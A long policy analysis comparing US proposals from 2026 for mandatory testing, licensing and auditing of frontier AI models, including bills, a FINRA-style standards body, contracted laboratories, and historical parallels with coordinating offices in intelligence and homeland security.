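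Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further, proposing a new cabinet-level agency that would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*). Development of advanced systems would stop until the agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, so legislators can't vote for the agency without also voting for the ban.

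Jason Poulos, a congressional candidate in Massachusetts, proposes a more conventional design in *A Federal AI Authority*. A single national authority would approve frontier models before release and regulate AI in hiring, housing, health and credit. Rasser's proposed security review agency, prompted by the June shutdown, has a narrower purpose.

Most other proposals from 2026 give new powers to an existing department. Sexton would have the Commerce centre decide whether a model is safe to release, or have the government license private auditors to check the companies. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in the Brookings Institution commentary *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, would require every frontier model to have a licence from "a designated government entity", which they do not name. The licence would depend on audits by approved private firms, using standards from a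 neutral technical agency such as NIST.

Three bills in Congress would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies. One sponsor, Sara Jacobs, defends it by saying that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private organisations for the testing.

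| Proposal | Where the power would sit | Freestanding agency? | What the government could do about a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | New licensing agency | Yes | Refuse or withdraw a licence |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Independent oversight body | Yes | Refuse a licence |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Energy Department | No | Fine a developer that releases a model without taking part |
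| Sexton | The Commerce centre, or private auditors under licence | No | Bar a model that fails |
| Beier and MacCarthy | An unnamed government entity | Left open | Refuse a licence |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | New regulator inside Commerce | No | Block a dangerous model |
| Sunstein | New commission | Yes | Issue emergency orders; licensing undecided |
| Sanders–Casar bill | New cabinet department | Yes | Refuse approval |
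| Poulos | New national authority | Yes | Refuse, limit or withdraw approval |

Congress could address most of the complaints about voluntary testing without creating a freestanding agency, because the Energy Department can compel access if required to by statute. The main added advantage of a separate commission used to be its independence from the president, but the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* largely removed it. Gadinis reads the ruling to mean that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, and that the president could fire the head of an AI agency at will.

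Sunstein largely accepts this. He suggests a president could publicly promise to remove commissioners only for good cause, though no court would enforce the promise. Poulos would fall back on dedicated funding, staggered terms and a parallel set of state regulators. These measures might help a little, but a president who wants a particular verdict can still find a commissioner who will give it.

A separate agency would have a budget that Congress could see and a head with no other job. The Commerce Secretary also promotes American exports, which a ban on a leading American model would hurt. That is a reasonable argument for a separate agency, but it is weaker than the argument for making the tests compulsory, and Congress would have to weigh it against the time and money it takes to build a new agency.

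### How mandatory testing would work

Suppose a company is planning a new model. It needs to know whether the law covers the model, preferably before it spends the money. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers any system whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the total for a standard model as

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text in its training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the bill covers it. If the company cuts the data to 15 trillion tokens, the total falls to 9 × 10²⁵ and the model escapes, although it may be nearly as capable.

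A company can calculate in advance whether its model will cross a computing threshold, which is the great advantage of using one. But Beier and MacCarthy call such thresholds arbitrary because they measure computing power and not risk. A capability threshold, like the one in the June executive order, is closer to what people worry about, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it meets the threshold. Sexton would use both measures. For instance, companies could have to notify the agency when a model crosses a computing threshold, and a quick screening test could then identify which models need the full set of tests.

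The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would also require developers to give the Energy Secretary, on request, a model's code, training data and weights (the trained values of its parameters), as well as details of how they built it. This is much more access than a login to the finished product would give. With the weights, testers can run the model on a classified computer and check what it does once they have removed its safeguards. A developer that refused, or that released a model without taking part, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no other penalty, so a rich enough company could pay the fine rather than comply.

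The bill's ban applies only when a developer makes a model available outside the company. A company could refuse to take part, pay the fines and keep using a powerful model internally for months. The SAFE AI Act would close part of that gap by requiring tests before internal deployment as well.

The law also has to settle how long the tests can take and what happens if the agency runs late. If a model can't be released until the agency approves it, a slow agency can keep a safe model off the market indefinitely. Sexton notes that frontier models appear every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. Automatic approval after a deadline has the opposite risk, that a slow agency lets a dangerous model through. Beier and MacCarthy choose automatic approval, as in American merger review, where companies notify the government of a large deal and may complete it if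 the waiting period ends without a challenge. OpenAI's blueprint has a similar deadline, and Khan observes that such a test binds companies only as far as the centre has the staff to finish it. In the 30-day example, one slow agency nearly used up the whole window. The need to finish on time is a good argument for a large staff, whether or not that staff belongs to a new agency.

The proposals differ on what follows the tests. The Hawley–Blumenthal programme would give the company a formal report on the risks it found, but a company that had cooperated could release the model however bad the report was. Sexton wants a decision on whether the model is safe to release, with time limits on any ban and early access for the people who defend critical infrastructure. Poulos lists four outcomes: approval, approval with conditions, a release in stages, and refusal. An agency would probably use the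 middle two most. If it found a model too helpful with virology, for example, it might let the company sell the model with those answers blocked, then test the block again a month later.

Tests are often inconclusive, so the law needs a rule on who bears the burden of proof. Poulos would make the developer prove safety with a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the agency had to prove danger instead, an inconclusive test would favour release. When two good testers disagree, the burden of proof could matter more than the test results.

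A company that loses will want to appeal. Sunstein would let courts review the commission's rules and fines, and probably its emergency orders. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no appeal process of its own. Judges can check that an agency followed its own procedures and gave reasons, but they are poorly placed to rerun a biology test. Courts are also slow, and if a company wins after 14 months, its model may no longer have buyers. A useful system would need a faster first step, such as a retest by different staff within two weeks, with the courts available afterwards.

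The work also needs funding, and that bill authorises no money for its programme. Sexton wants Congress to give the Commerce centre at least $100 million a year, compared with the $15 million he estimates it has now (other estimates are nearer $10 million). Sunstein raises the possibility that AI companies could pay, as drug companies already do for reviews of their medicines. If a $100 million annual cost were split equally among 15 models, the fee would be a little under $7 million per model. Fees would protect the agency from a hostile appropriations committee, but they would also make it dependent on the companies it judges.

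### Large developers and newcomers

When the head of a leading AI company asks Congress to require licences, the obvious suspicion is that the aim is to hold back rivals, who would need them too. Khan compares audits and mandatory tests to a tollbooth for start-ups trying to join the frontier. The delay may hurt a start-up more than the fee. During a two-month review, an established company can keep selling its previous model, while a start-up with one product has to pay salaries with nothing to sell.

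Supporters reply that a high threshold exempts nearly all small companies. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so a developer that reaches the threshold already has substantial funding. Congress could also pay for the tests from general taxation or set fees by revenue, and a firm deadline would limit the harm from delays. Government tests might cost newcomers less than private audits. Khan thinks a government-run process could also be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry, because there are only about five frontier developers to assess.

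These replies deal with much of the cost, but large developers would have another advantage. They know more about frontier models than anyone else, so the agency will ask them to help design its tests, which will give them a good idea of how to pass. Blumenthal's 2023 warning applies here, and lower fees for start-ups would not solve this problem. The objection is therefore strong against flat fees and open-ended reviews but weaker against compulsory testing, provided the agency has enough experts of its own to challenge the companies.

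### Laws that go out of date

Congress might also write tests into the statute that make sense in 2027 but are outdated by 2029. A hacking exercise that separates strong models from weak ones today may soon be so easy that every model passes it. The usual solution is to require testing in the statute and let the agency decide what the tests contain. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill mostly does this. It requires that attempts to get past safeguards "match or exceed" the methods its testers expect in the real world, a standard that rises as attackers improve.

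The bill is much less flexible about its threshold. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but Congress would have to pass a joint resolution before the change took effect. In the meantime, better training methods would let developers build dangerous models below the threshold, while cheaper computing would bring more small companies above it each year, making the problem for newcomers worse.

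An agency with power to make rules could change the number itself, though not quickly. Khan notes that binding requirements normally have to go through public notice, a comment period and a reasoned explanation for each change. That process restrains officials who might bend the rules for a favoured company, but it can easily take longer than a generation of models lasts. It also works badly for secret tests, because the agency can't ask the public to comment on questions it won't show them. The agency could sensibly set out the harms and the companies' duties in public rules, and let the testers change individual questions and methods without a new rule each time. Companies would lose some certainty about what they had to pass.

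For some risks, nobody yet has a test good enough to write into rules. Khan notes that specialists have not agreed how to measure loss of control or progress towards AI that improves itself, and that even tests for cyber and biological risks lack a settled method. A mandatory regime could start with partial tests and improve them, but it should not treat a pass as proof of safety.

Khan is more worried about a law that cancels state rules before the federal tests are ready. California already requires its largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and a federal law could remove those duties years before it replaced them. The three Commerce bills avoid this by leaving stronger state laws in force. Keeping those laws matters most under the SAFE AI Act, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary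 could, however, issue emergency orders almost immediately.

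## Options between the two: a stronger existing office, a contracted laboratory, an industry-funded body

A government that finds a coordinating office too weak and a new agency too slow has other options. It can give the Commerce Department's testing centre a firmer legal basis and more money. It can pay a contractor to run a testing laboratory outside the civil service. Or it can supervise a private body funded by the AI companies. These designs differ in who tests the models, who pays and who decides what happens to a model that does badly, though several don't assign that decision to any particular body.

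### Enlarging the Commerce centre

Six days after the Commerce Secretary's letter took Anthropic's models offline, Representative Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the testing centre into law. The version that went to committee, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would keep the centre inside NIST and keep its agreements with developers voluntary. The centre could run classified tests but would have no power to make or enforce rules. Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a Senate bill that would do much the same.

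The House bill would give the centre a right to be heard, which it lacked in June. The White House would have to include the centre's director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Under that rule, Chris Fall would have had a good claim to take part in the decision on Fable 5, if a day of hurried discussion counts as an interagency process, but nobody would have had to follow his advice.

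Another clause could weaken that right. The bill bars government at any level from using information a company shares with the centre to regulate that company's related activities. Companies will cooperate more readily on those terms, but officials may be unable to act on even the centre's most alarming finding if it depends on information the company shared.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice what Congress appropriated for 2026, and would lapse after five years. It would also let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the sum "insufficient", offered an amendment for $100 million and withdrew it. An amendment to lift the cap on experts was also offered and withdrawn. Transformer traces the $20 million to a House procedural rule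 that limits how much new bills can authorise. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, the last action listed in the American Institute of Physics tracker *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that, under the bill, the centre could do roughly what it does now, but slightly better and slightly more of it.

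Some lawmakers would also like to move the centre. According to Transformer, members of the House Science Committee have discussed the departments of Energy, War and State as possible homes, because Commerce's main mission is economic growth and that may conflict with safety. The bill itself would only allow the Commerce Secretary to study moving the centre to another part of the department or making it an agency there, so a secretary who likes the present arrangement could skip the study.

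The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which uses figures from mid-2025, proposes a much larger centre with 80 to 150 technical staff and a computing site with no connection to outside networks. The site would be isolated because some tests require the model's weights and secret weapons data on the same machine, and a foreign government would want to steal both. It would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that trained one version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Setup would still cost $155 million to $275 million, or roughly eight to fourteen years of funding at the House bill's $20 million a year. In the meantime, the centre could borrow classified computers from the Energy Department, but it would again depend on another agency's schedule.

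### Private auditors under a government licence

Obernolte and Trahan proposed a more ambitious plan in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released on 4 June. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office lists $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, plus income from fees. Transformer notes that the draft would also move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department.

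The centre would license private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organisations. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one. The developer would first publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The auditor would then check whether the framework was good enough and whether the developer followed it. This differs from testing a model, because an auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised without repeating any of them.

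The auditor would have to weigh benefits against risks to decide what is good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $5 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million, so the model passes. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is $10 billion and it fails. A hacking test can show what a model can do, but not which probability is right. The auditor would have to estimate both the probability and the benefits, probably using evidence supplied largely by the company.

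A developer would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations, as Transformer points out. The draft would also protect auditors from lawsuits over losses caused by a model they had audited, though an auditor that missed a serious flaw could lose its licence.

The draft failed mainly over a different issue, a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the ban a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors never introduced the draft and tried to pass parts of it separately. Its failure is therefore weak evidence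 of whether Congress would accept a $100 million testing centre.

One of those parts became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed its limits on state laws, according to an account on Capitol Releases, which republishes statements from Congress. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the revised version. In another statement there, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far but still wanted changes.

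The July bill would give the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of the centre's director. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed auditor. Developers in a lower tier, starting at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, would need a simpler annual audit.

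Under the July bill, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it, and would have to justify the order at a quick hearing if the company demanded one.

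These rules would have improved on the June letter, which gave Anthropic no specific details of the security concern. The bill would also make such orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials who gave a different reason, such as ordinary export control, might still be able to avoid the hearing.

An auditor under the July bill would face pressure from two sides. The company chooses its auditor, so a harsh one may lose the contract. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the Under Secretary to revoke an auditor's licence if the models it verified failed the risk standard. The auditor could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate fix that the company had not made. An auditor worried about its licence would therefore have good reason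 to list every flaw it could think of, and the serious ones might be hard to find in a long report.

The Under Secretary could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it. If better training methods produced dangerous models below the threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for creating the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions and then setting a 180-day deadline for all the main regulations. The criticism is fair. Trahan's summary also lists no funding for the office, and the rules on licensing auditors alone would have to cover conflicts of interest, testing methods and trade secrets. Trahan's November revision addresses part of the criticism by creating an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary.

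| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Testing centre, inside NIST | Testing centre, in Commerce but outside NIST | New under secretary in Commerce |
| Who checks the models or the companies | The centre, if the developer agrees | Licensed private auditors; the centre also evaluates models | Licensed private auditors |
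| Who pays | Congress, up to $20 million a year | Congress, up to $100 million a year, plus fees; developers hire the auditors | Developers hire the auditors |
| Who could stop a release | Nobody, under this bill | Attorneys general could ask a court to act on violations | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| Progress | Through committee on 25 June | Never introduced | Introduced on 23 July; revised in November |

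Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was pressing in August for a committee vote in September. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that he also wanted rules on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the July bill after its referral to two House committees. Both introduced bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

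### Hiring a contractor to run the laboratory

More money would not free the Commerce centre from federal hiring rules. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. The memo therefore proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC).

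In a good arrangement of this kind, the sponsor sets the questions and leaves the methods to the laboratory. NASA, for example, chose to send a new rover to Mars and assigned the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages, to build and operate it. The National AI Laboratory would have a similar role, developing tests, running them on new models and looking for security flaws. Congress would fund it through the Commerce Department's budget, the existing centre would supervise it, and government officials would still decide what to do about the results.

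The Federation suggests two possible sizes. A prototype with dozens of staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-sponsored centre at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is roughly $186,000 per employee, which has to cover salaries, computers, offices and everything else. A laboratory paying anything close to AI industry wages could employ far fewer than 700 people on that budget, so freedom from the federal pay scale would help only if Congress also funded higher salaries.

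A new laboratory would also take time to set up, as recent ones have needed about 18 months from the first announcement. Commerce announced its existing cybersecurity centre in April 2013 and awarded the contract to the non-profit MITRE in September 2014. AI companies release frontier models every few months, so several generations would come out before the laboratory tested its first model. A temporary team at the Commerce centre could test models in the meantime, but it would have to hire from the same small group of experts as the laboratory.

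The Federation of American Scientists' later proposal, published in October 2026, avoids most of that delay by having the Pentagon designate existing federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) as outside assessors under the June executive order. It names four candidates, including the Software Engineering Institute and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They already have contracts, cleared staff and secure buildings, and their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, in which an outside assessor checks a service's security before officials approve it.

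The first memo argues that existing centres can't do the job, citing the Software Engineering Institute, whose AI work concentrates on defence. But the later memo recommends the same institute as an assessor. Both can be right, since the June order covers only cyber capabilities, which a defence laboratory may well be good at testing. However, federal rules require the sponsor of a new FFRDC to show that existing sources can't meet its need. If the Pentagon's laboratories did well as assessors, Commerce might find it harder to justify its own laboratory for the wider work on biology and loss of control.

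Outside assessors would answer part of the Federation's objection that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it. However, they would work under contract to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. Even if they were independent of OpenAI, they might hesitate to embarrass the department that renews their contracts. A sponsor outside the Pentagon could more easily ask for a second opinion, even if the same laboratory did the work.

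The first memo describes problems with such laboratories. The Energy Department tightened supervision of its laboratories after complaints about its management, and then faced complaints about micromanagement. Other critics say agencies renew contracts without seriously considering alternatives. A contractor gives the government more freedom over hiring, but Commerce would still need enough experts of its own to judge the laboratory's work.

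### A private body that companies pay for

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join FINRA, which writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it, and the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

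*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes how the AI version would work. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and testers would look for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, it would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States, which would give the body power over releases. Under Hassabis's plan, a board of independent technical experts would review the models, and government agencies and the national laboratories would help design the tests.

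The Treasury had been developing a similar plan with Scott Bessent's involvement. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes an independent regulator that would report to the SEC and let banks and AI companies set safety standards together. Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, which Trump had not yet seen. The body's funding, the tests it would require and the SEC's exact role remained unclear.

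Hassabis's plan won praise from Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who seldom agree. After the June shutdown, companies had an interest in a process with known rules and a 30-day limit. David Sacks, who still advised Trump, disagreed. A strong new Chinese model had just come out, and he blamed America for "tying itself in knots" with demands for government approval.

The administration had not publicly adopted the Treasury plan when that report appeared. The August framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it borrowed from the plan. Bessent could raise the idea again in the Super Intelligence Force.

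The law requires brokers to deal with FINRA, and the SEC has decades of experience in their business. An AI body could start with volunteers, but making its approval a condition of release would almost certainly take an act of Congress. Because the SEC knows much more about protecting investors than about biological weapons, it could check whether the body followed its procedures but would have to borrow experts to judge the quality of a biology test.

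### Paying the examiner

In an article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy say a body modelled on FINRA could be reasonable, but they doubt that people will trust it if the AI companies pay for it. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST, and Duffy works on technology policy at the Council.

They cite the credit-rating industry before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. Banks paid agencies to rate the bonds they wanted to sell. A bank that disliked a rating could take its next bond to a more generous agency, which gave the agencies a strong reason to be generous. FINRA tries to limit its members' influence by requiring public governors to outnumber industry ones on its board. Nguyen and colleagues reply that public governors can also acquire conflicts of interest, which gradually shift the board's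 priorities.

The comparison with rating agencies is more worrying for the private auditors in the FRONTIER Act than for a single standards body. Licensed auditors would compete for customers, and there are only about five frontier developers, so an auditor that lost one could lose a fifth of its market. With a single standards body, a company has no rival to take its model to. The main danger there is that the companies that supply the body's money and many of its experts could gradually shape the tests without ever asking for a better score.

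The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each of them. A company could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with its next contract. This would be an improvement, and it would fit either the FRONTIER Act or a standards body. But the remedy is only partial because the fee is opt-in, so a company that expected a bad audit could stay out. Compulsory fees would again probably need a law.

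Nguyen and colleagues also point to problems that FINRA has never had. A brokerage inspection doesn't produce national security secrets, but a test of a frontier model might show how to attack a power grid. The body would also be an extremely attractive target for spies because it would have early access to every leading developer's models. If it handed all its sensitive work to the intelligence agencies, it could become an extension of them without their safeguards. If it avoided sensitive work, it could miss the most dangerous capabilities, and a foreign rival might find them first.

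Foreign governments may not accept a safety rating from an American body that American companies fund. The public may also wonder why it tests for cyber attacks but not for harm to jobs or privacy. A certificate for one version of a model can be out of date soon after the company changes the model.

The three writers would therefore separate jobs that Hassabis's plan combines. A neutral group that takes no money from AI companies would define "safe" and "tested". The companies would pay for shared testing tools, which an engineering group such as MLCommons could maintain. Public-interest institutions would run the tests. RAND, for example, could bring its experience of classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology its knowledge of civil rights.

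Companies would have to promise both money and access for several years, so that they couldn't withdraw either after a bad result. The access would include models they use only internally. A small cleared group in the intelligence community would advise the testers about threats but would not write the tests. The public would see an unclassified rating, the developer would receive confidential findings, and officials with clearances would get the most sensitive details. The body would certify a company's continuing safety process instead of treating a single test as proof that a model is safe.

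Keeping company money away from the standards is the best part of this design, because whoever writes the standards decides what counts as a pass. But the article does not say where the neutral money would come from, or who would decide whether to stop a release. The work would be split among a standards group, an engineering group, several testing institutions and the intelligence agencies. With only 30 days to test a model, the design would need a coordinating body to get them all to start on time and to settle their disagreements.

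## Can a small body make other agencies act? The record in intelligence and homeland security

Busy agencies tend not to start on time or settle their disagreements for an office that can't give them orders. American presidents and Congresses have still set up such offices for decades, usually after a scare. Four of them had the job of getting larger, older agencies to share what they knew and work to a common plan, which is roughly the job a coordinator of model testing would have. They are the Central Intelligence Group (1946), the White House Office of Homeland Security (2001), the Director of National Intelligence, whom Congress put over the spy agencies in 2004, and the National Cyber Director (2021).

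Nearly every coordinating office produces a strategy, so a strategy is a poor sign of success. A better sign is that an agency did something for the office that it would otherwise have refused or delayed. Outsiders seldom see this because agencies rarely announce it. The disputes that historians record are often the ones the coordinator lost, which probably makes coordinators look somewhat weaker than they are.

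### The Central Intelligence Group

President Truman closed the wartime spy service, the Office of Strategic Services, in the autumn of 1945. Several departments then competed to inform him about events abroad. Michael Warner, a CIA historian, writes that nobody, including Truman, knew exactly what they wanted in its place, while each department "knew fully what sorts of results it wanted to avoid".

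Truman's directive of 22 January 1946 (Truman Library, 1946) created a National Intelligence Authority made up of the Secretaries of State, War and the Navy and a personal representative of the president. Each secretary had to assign people and facilities "from time to time", within existing funds. Those people formed the Central Intelligence Group, under a Director of Central Intelligence. The group had no statute, budget or employees of its own.

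It did have a procedure for disagreements. Under a directive in the CIA's *Index of NIA Directives*, the director could go ahead with a recommendation if the departments' intelligence chiefs all agreed and already had the authority to carry it out. If one of them objected, the director had to send the objection to the secretaries along with the proposal. If the secretaries approved the recommendation, it was binding on every department, but the intelligence chiefs were responsible for carrying it out, including any who had objected.

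The first director, Sidney Souers, was a naval reserve officer who wanted to return to private life. According to the State Department's official history, he moved carefully because he knew he depended on three departments for people and funds. The group's main product in his five months was a daily summary of foreign news for Truman. Even that annoyed the State Department, which thought informing the president about foreign affairs was its job.

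His successor, General Hoyt Vandenberg, was less patient and wanted control of the money. The secretaries asked James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, to find a solution with the Bureau of the Budget. The result was a complicated procedure in which the three departments still supplied the funds, but the director controlled them after the transfer. The State Department's historians call this the first step towards making the group autonomous. In the same months the coordinating body began to turn into an operating agency, as Vandenberg won permission to do original research and run secret agents, and took over what remained of the wartime service.

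The group also had a legal problem. A 1944 law barred any agency created by a president from spending money after its first year unless Congress had specifically provided the money. The secretaries maintained that the group didn't need legislation because it was a "cooperative interdepartmental activity", a rationale that an official CIA history (1968) calls questionable. The National Security Act of 1947 resolved the problem by replacing the group with the CIA, 20 months after Truman's directive.

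In *Flawed by Design* (1999), the political scientist Amy Zegart gives a reason to doubt that the coordinator failed simply for lack of a statute. She argues that the armed services cared more about the details of the 1947 act than most members of Congress did, and that they used their influence to protect their own intelligence units. The resulting agency, the CIA, had a statute and a staff and could do a great deal of work itself, but it had little power over those units. For decades afterwards, the Director of Central Intelligence was the nominal head of all American intelligence, while the Pentagon controlled most of the money.

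### The White House Office of Homeland Security

Souers had little power over the departments. Tom Ridge, who became the first head of the Office of Homeland Security on 8 October 2001, had influence with the president. President Bush set up the office by executive order less than a month after the September 11 attacks. Davis (2002), in the RAND paper *Organizing for Homeland Security*, cites the office's place in the Executive Office of the President and its director's cabinet rank as signs of the importance Bush gave it. Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania, was also a personal friend of Bush.

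The office's main task was to develop a national strategy against terrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Office*. Bush ordered departments to give it their information on terrorist threats inside the country, as far as the law allowed. Ridge could review the agencies' budgets but had no legal authority to change or reject them, so he had less formal control than the White House's drug policy director, according to Government Executive's *Office of Homeland Security needs more power, lawmakers say* (2001). Representative Jim Gibbons, a Nevada Republican, said the White House could not enforce its strategy unless Ridge wrote his own homeland security budget.

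According to the Congressional Research Service, Ridge replied that easy access to the president gave him all the authority he needed. That was a fair description for a few months. He negotiated a border agreement with Canada in December 2001, and Bush's next budget request roughly doubled spending on homeland security, though Bush already wanted both.

Ridge proposed merging the main border agencies, which belonged to several departments, but the cabinet secretaries who ran those departments objected and the plan stalled. The secretaries had access to the president, as Ridge did, and they had thousands of employees and large budgets to defend. Ridge also declined to testify formally before Congress, saying that he was a presidential adviser. His refusal gave senators who wanted an office created by law another argument for one.

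In June 2002 Bush proposed a Department of Homeland Security, after a few aides had drafted the plan in secret so that the cabinet couldn't stop it. Congress passed the law that November. The department took in the border agencies, but the FBI, the CIA and the Pentagon stayed outside it, so the White House kept a homeland security staff to coordinate them. Ridge's office had lasted just over a year. It was not a complete failure, because it had written the strategy and its study of the government's structure had contributed to the plan for the department, but it could not make a cabinet secretary give anything up.

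### The Director of National Intelligence

The 9/11 Commission thought intelligence needed someone with more control than either Ridge or the Director of Central Intelligence had. In its July 2004 report, the commission asked Congress to create a National Intelligence Director. Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act that December, after House allies of the Pentagon fought to protect its intelligence agencies.

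| | What the Commission asked for | What the act granted |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The director receives the whole national intelligence budget, divides it among the agencies and moves it as priorities change | The director draws up that budget and directs its division, but can move only limited sums without an agency's consent |
| Agency heads | The director submits the main nominations to the president | The director recommends a head for the CIA and must agree to the choice for the NSA and two other Pentagon agencies |
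| Information | Agencies share it across the whole community | The director has access to all national intelligence unless the president decides otherwise |
| Location and size | In the Executive Office of the President, with a staff of several hundred | Outside the Executive Office |
| Counterterrorism center | It plans joint operations and assigns the work, which other agencies carry out | Much the same |

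The limit on moving money shows how much the Pentagon's allies won. Without an agency's consent, the director must take less than $150 million from it in a year, and less than 5 per cent of its national intelligence budget. The director can therefore take just under $50 million from an agency with a budget of $1 billion, and just under $150 million, or 1.5 per cent, from one with $10 billion. The act also required the president to issue guidelines ensuring that the director did not override the legal responsibilities of department heads, which gave the Secretary of Defense grounds to object to almost any instruction.

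In the best-known dispute, the Director of National Intelligence lost to the CIA despite a clear line of authority. Under the act, the head of the CIA reports to the director. In 2009 the director, Dennis Blair, claimed the right to choose the senior American intelligence representative in each foreign capital, a role that normally went to the CIA's station chief. Leon Panetta, then head of the CIA, told its officers to carry on as before. After months of argument the White House sided with the CIA, and Blair left the following May.

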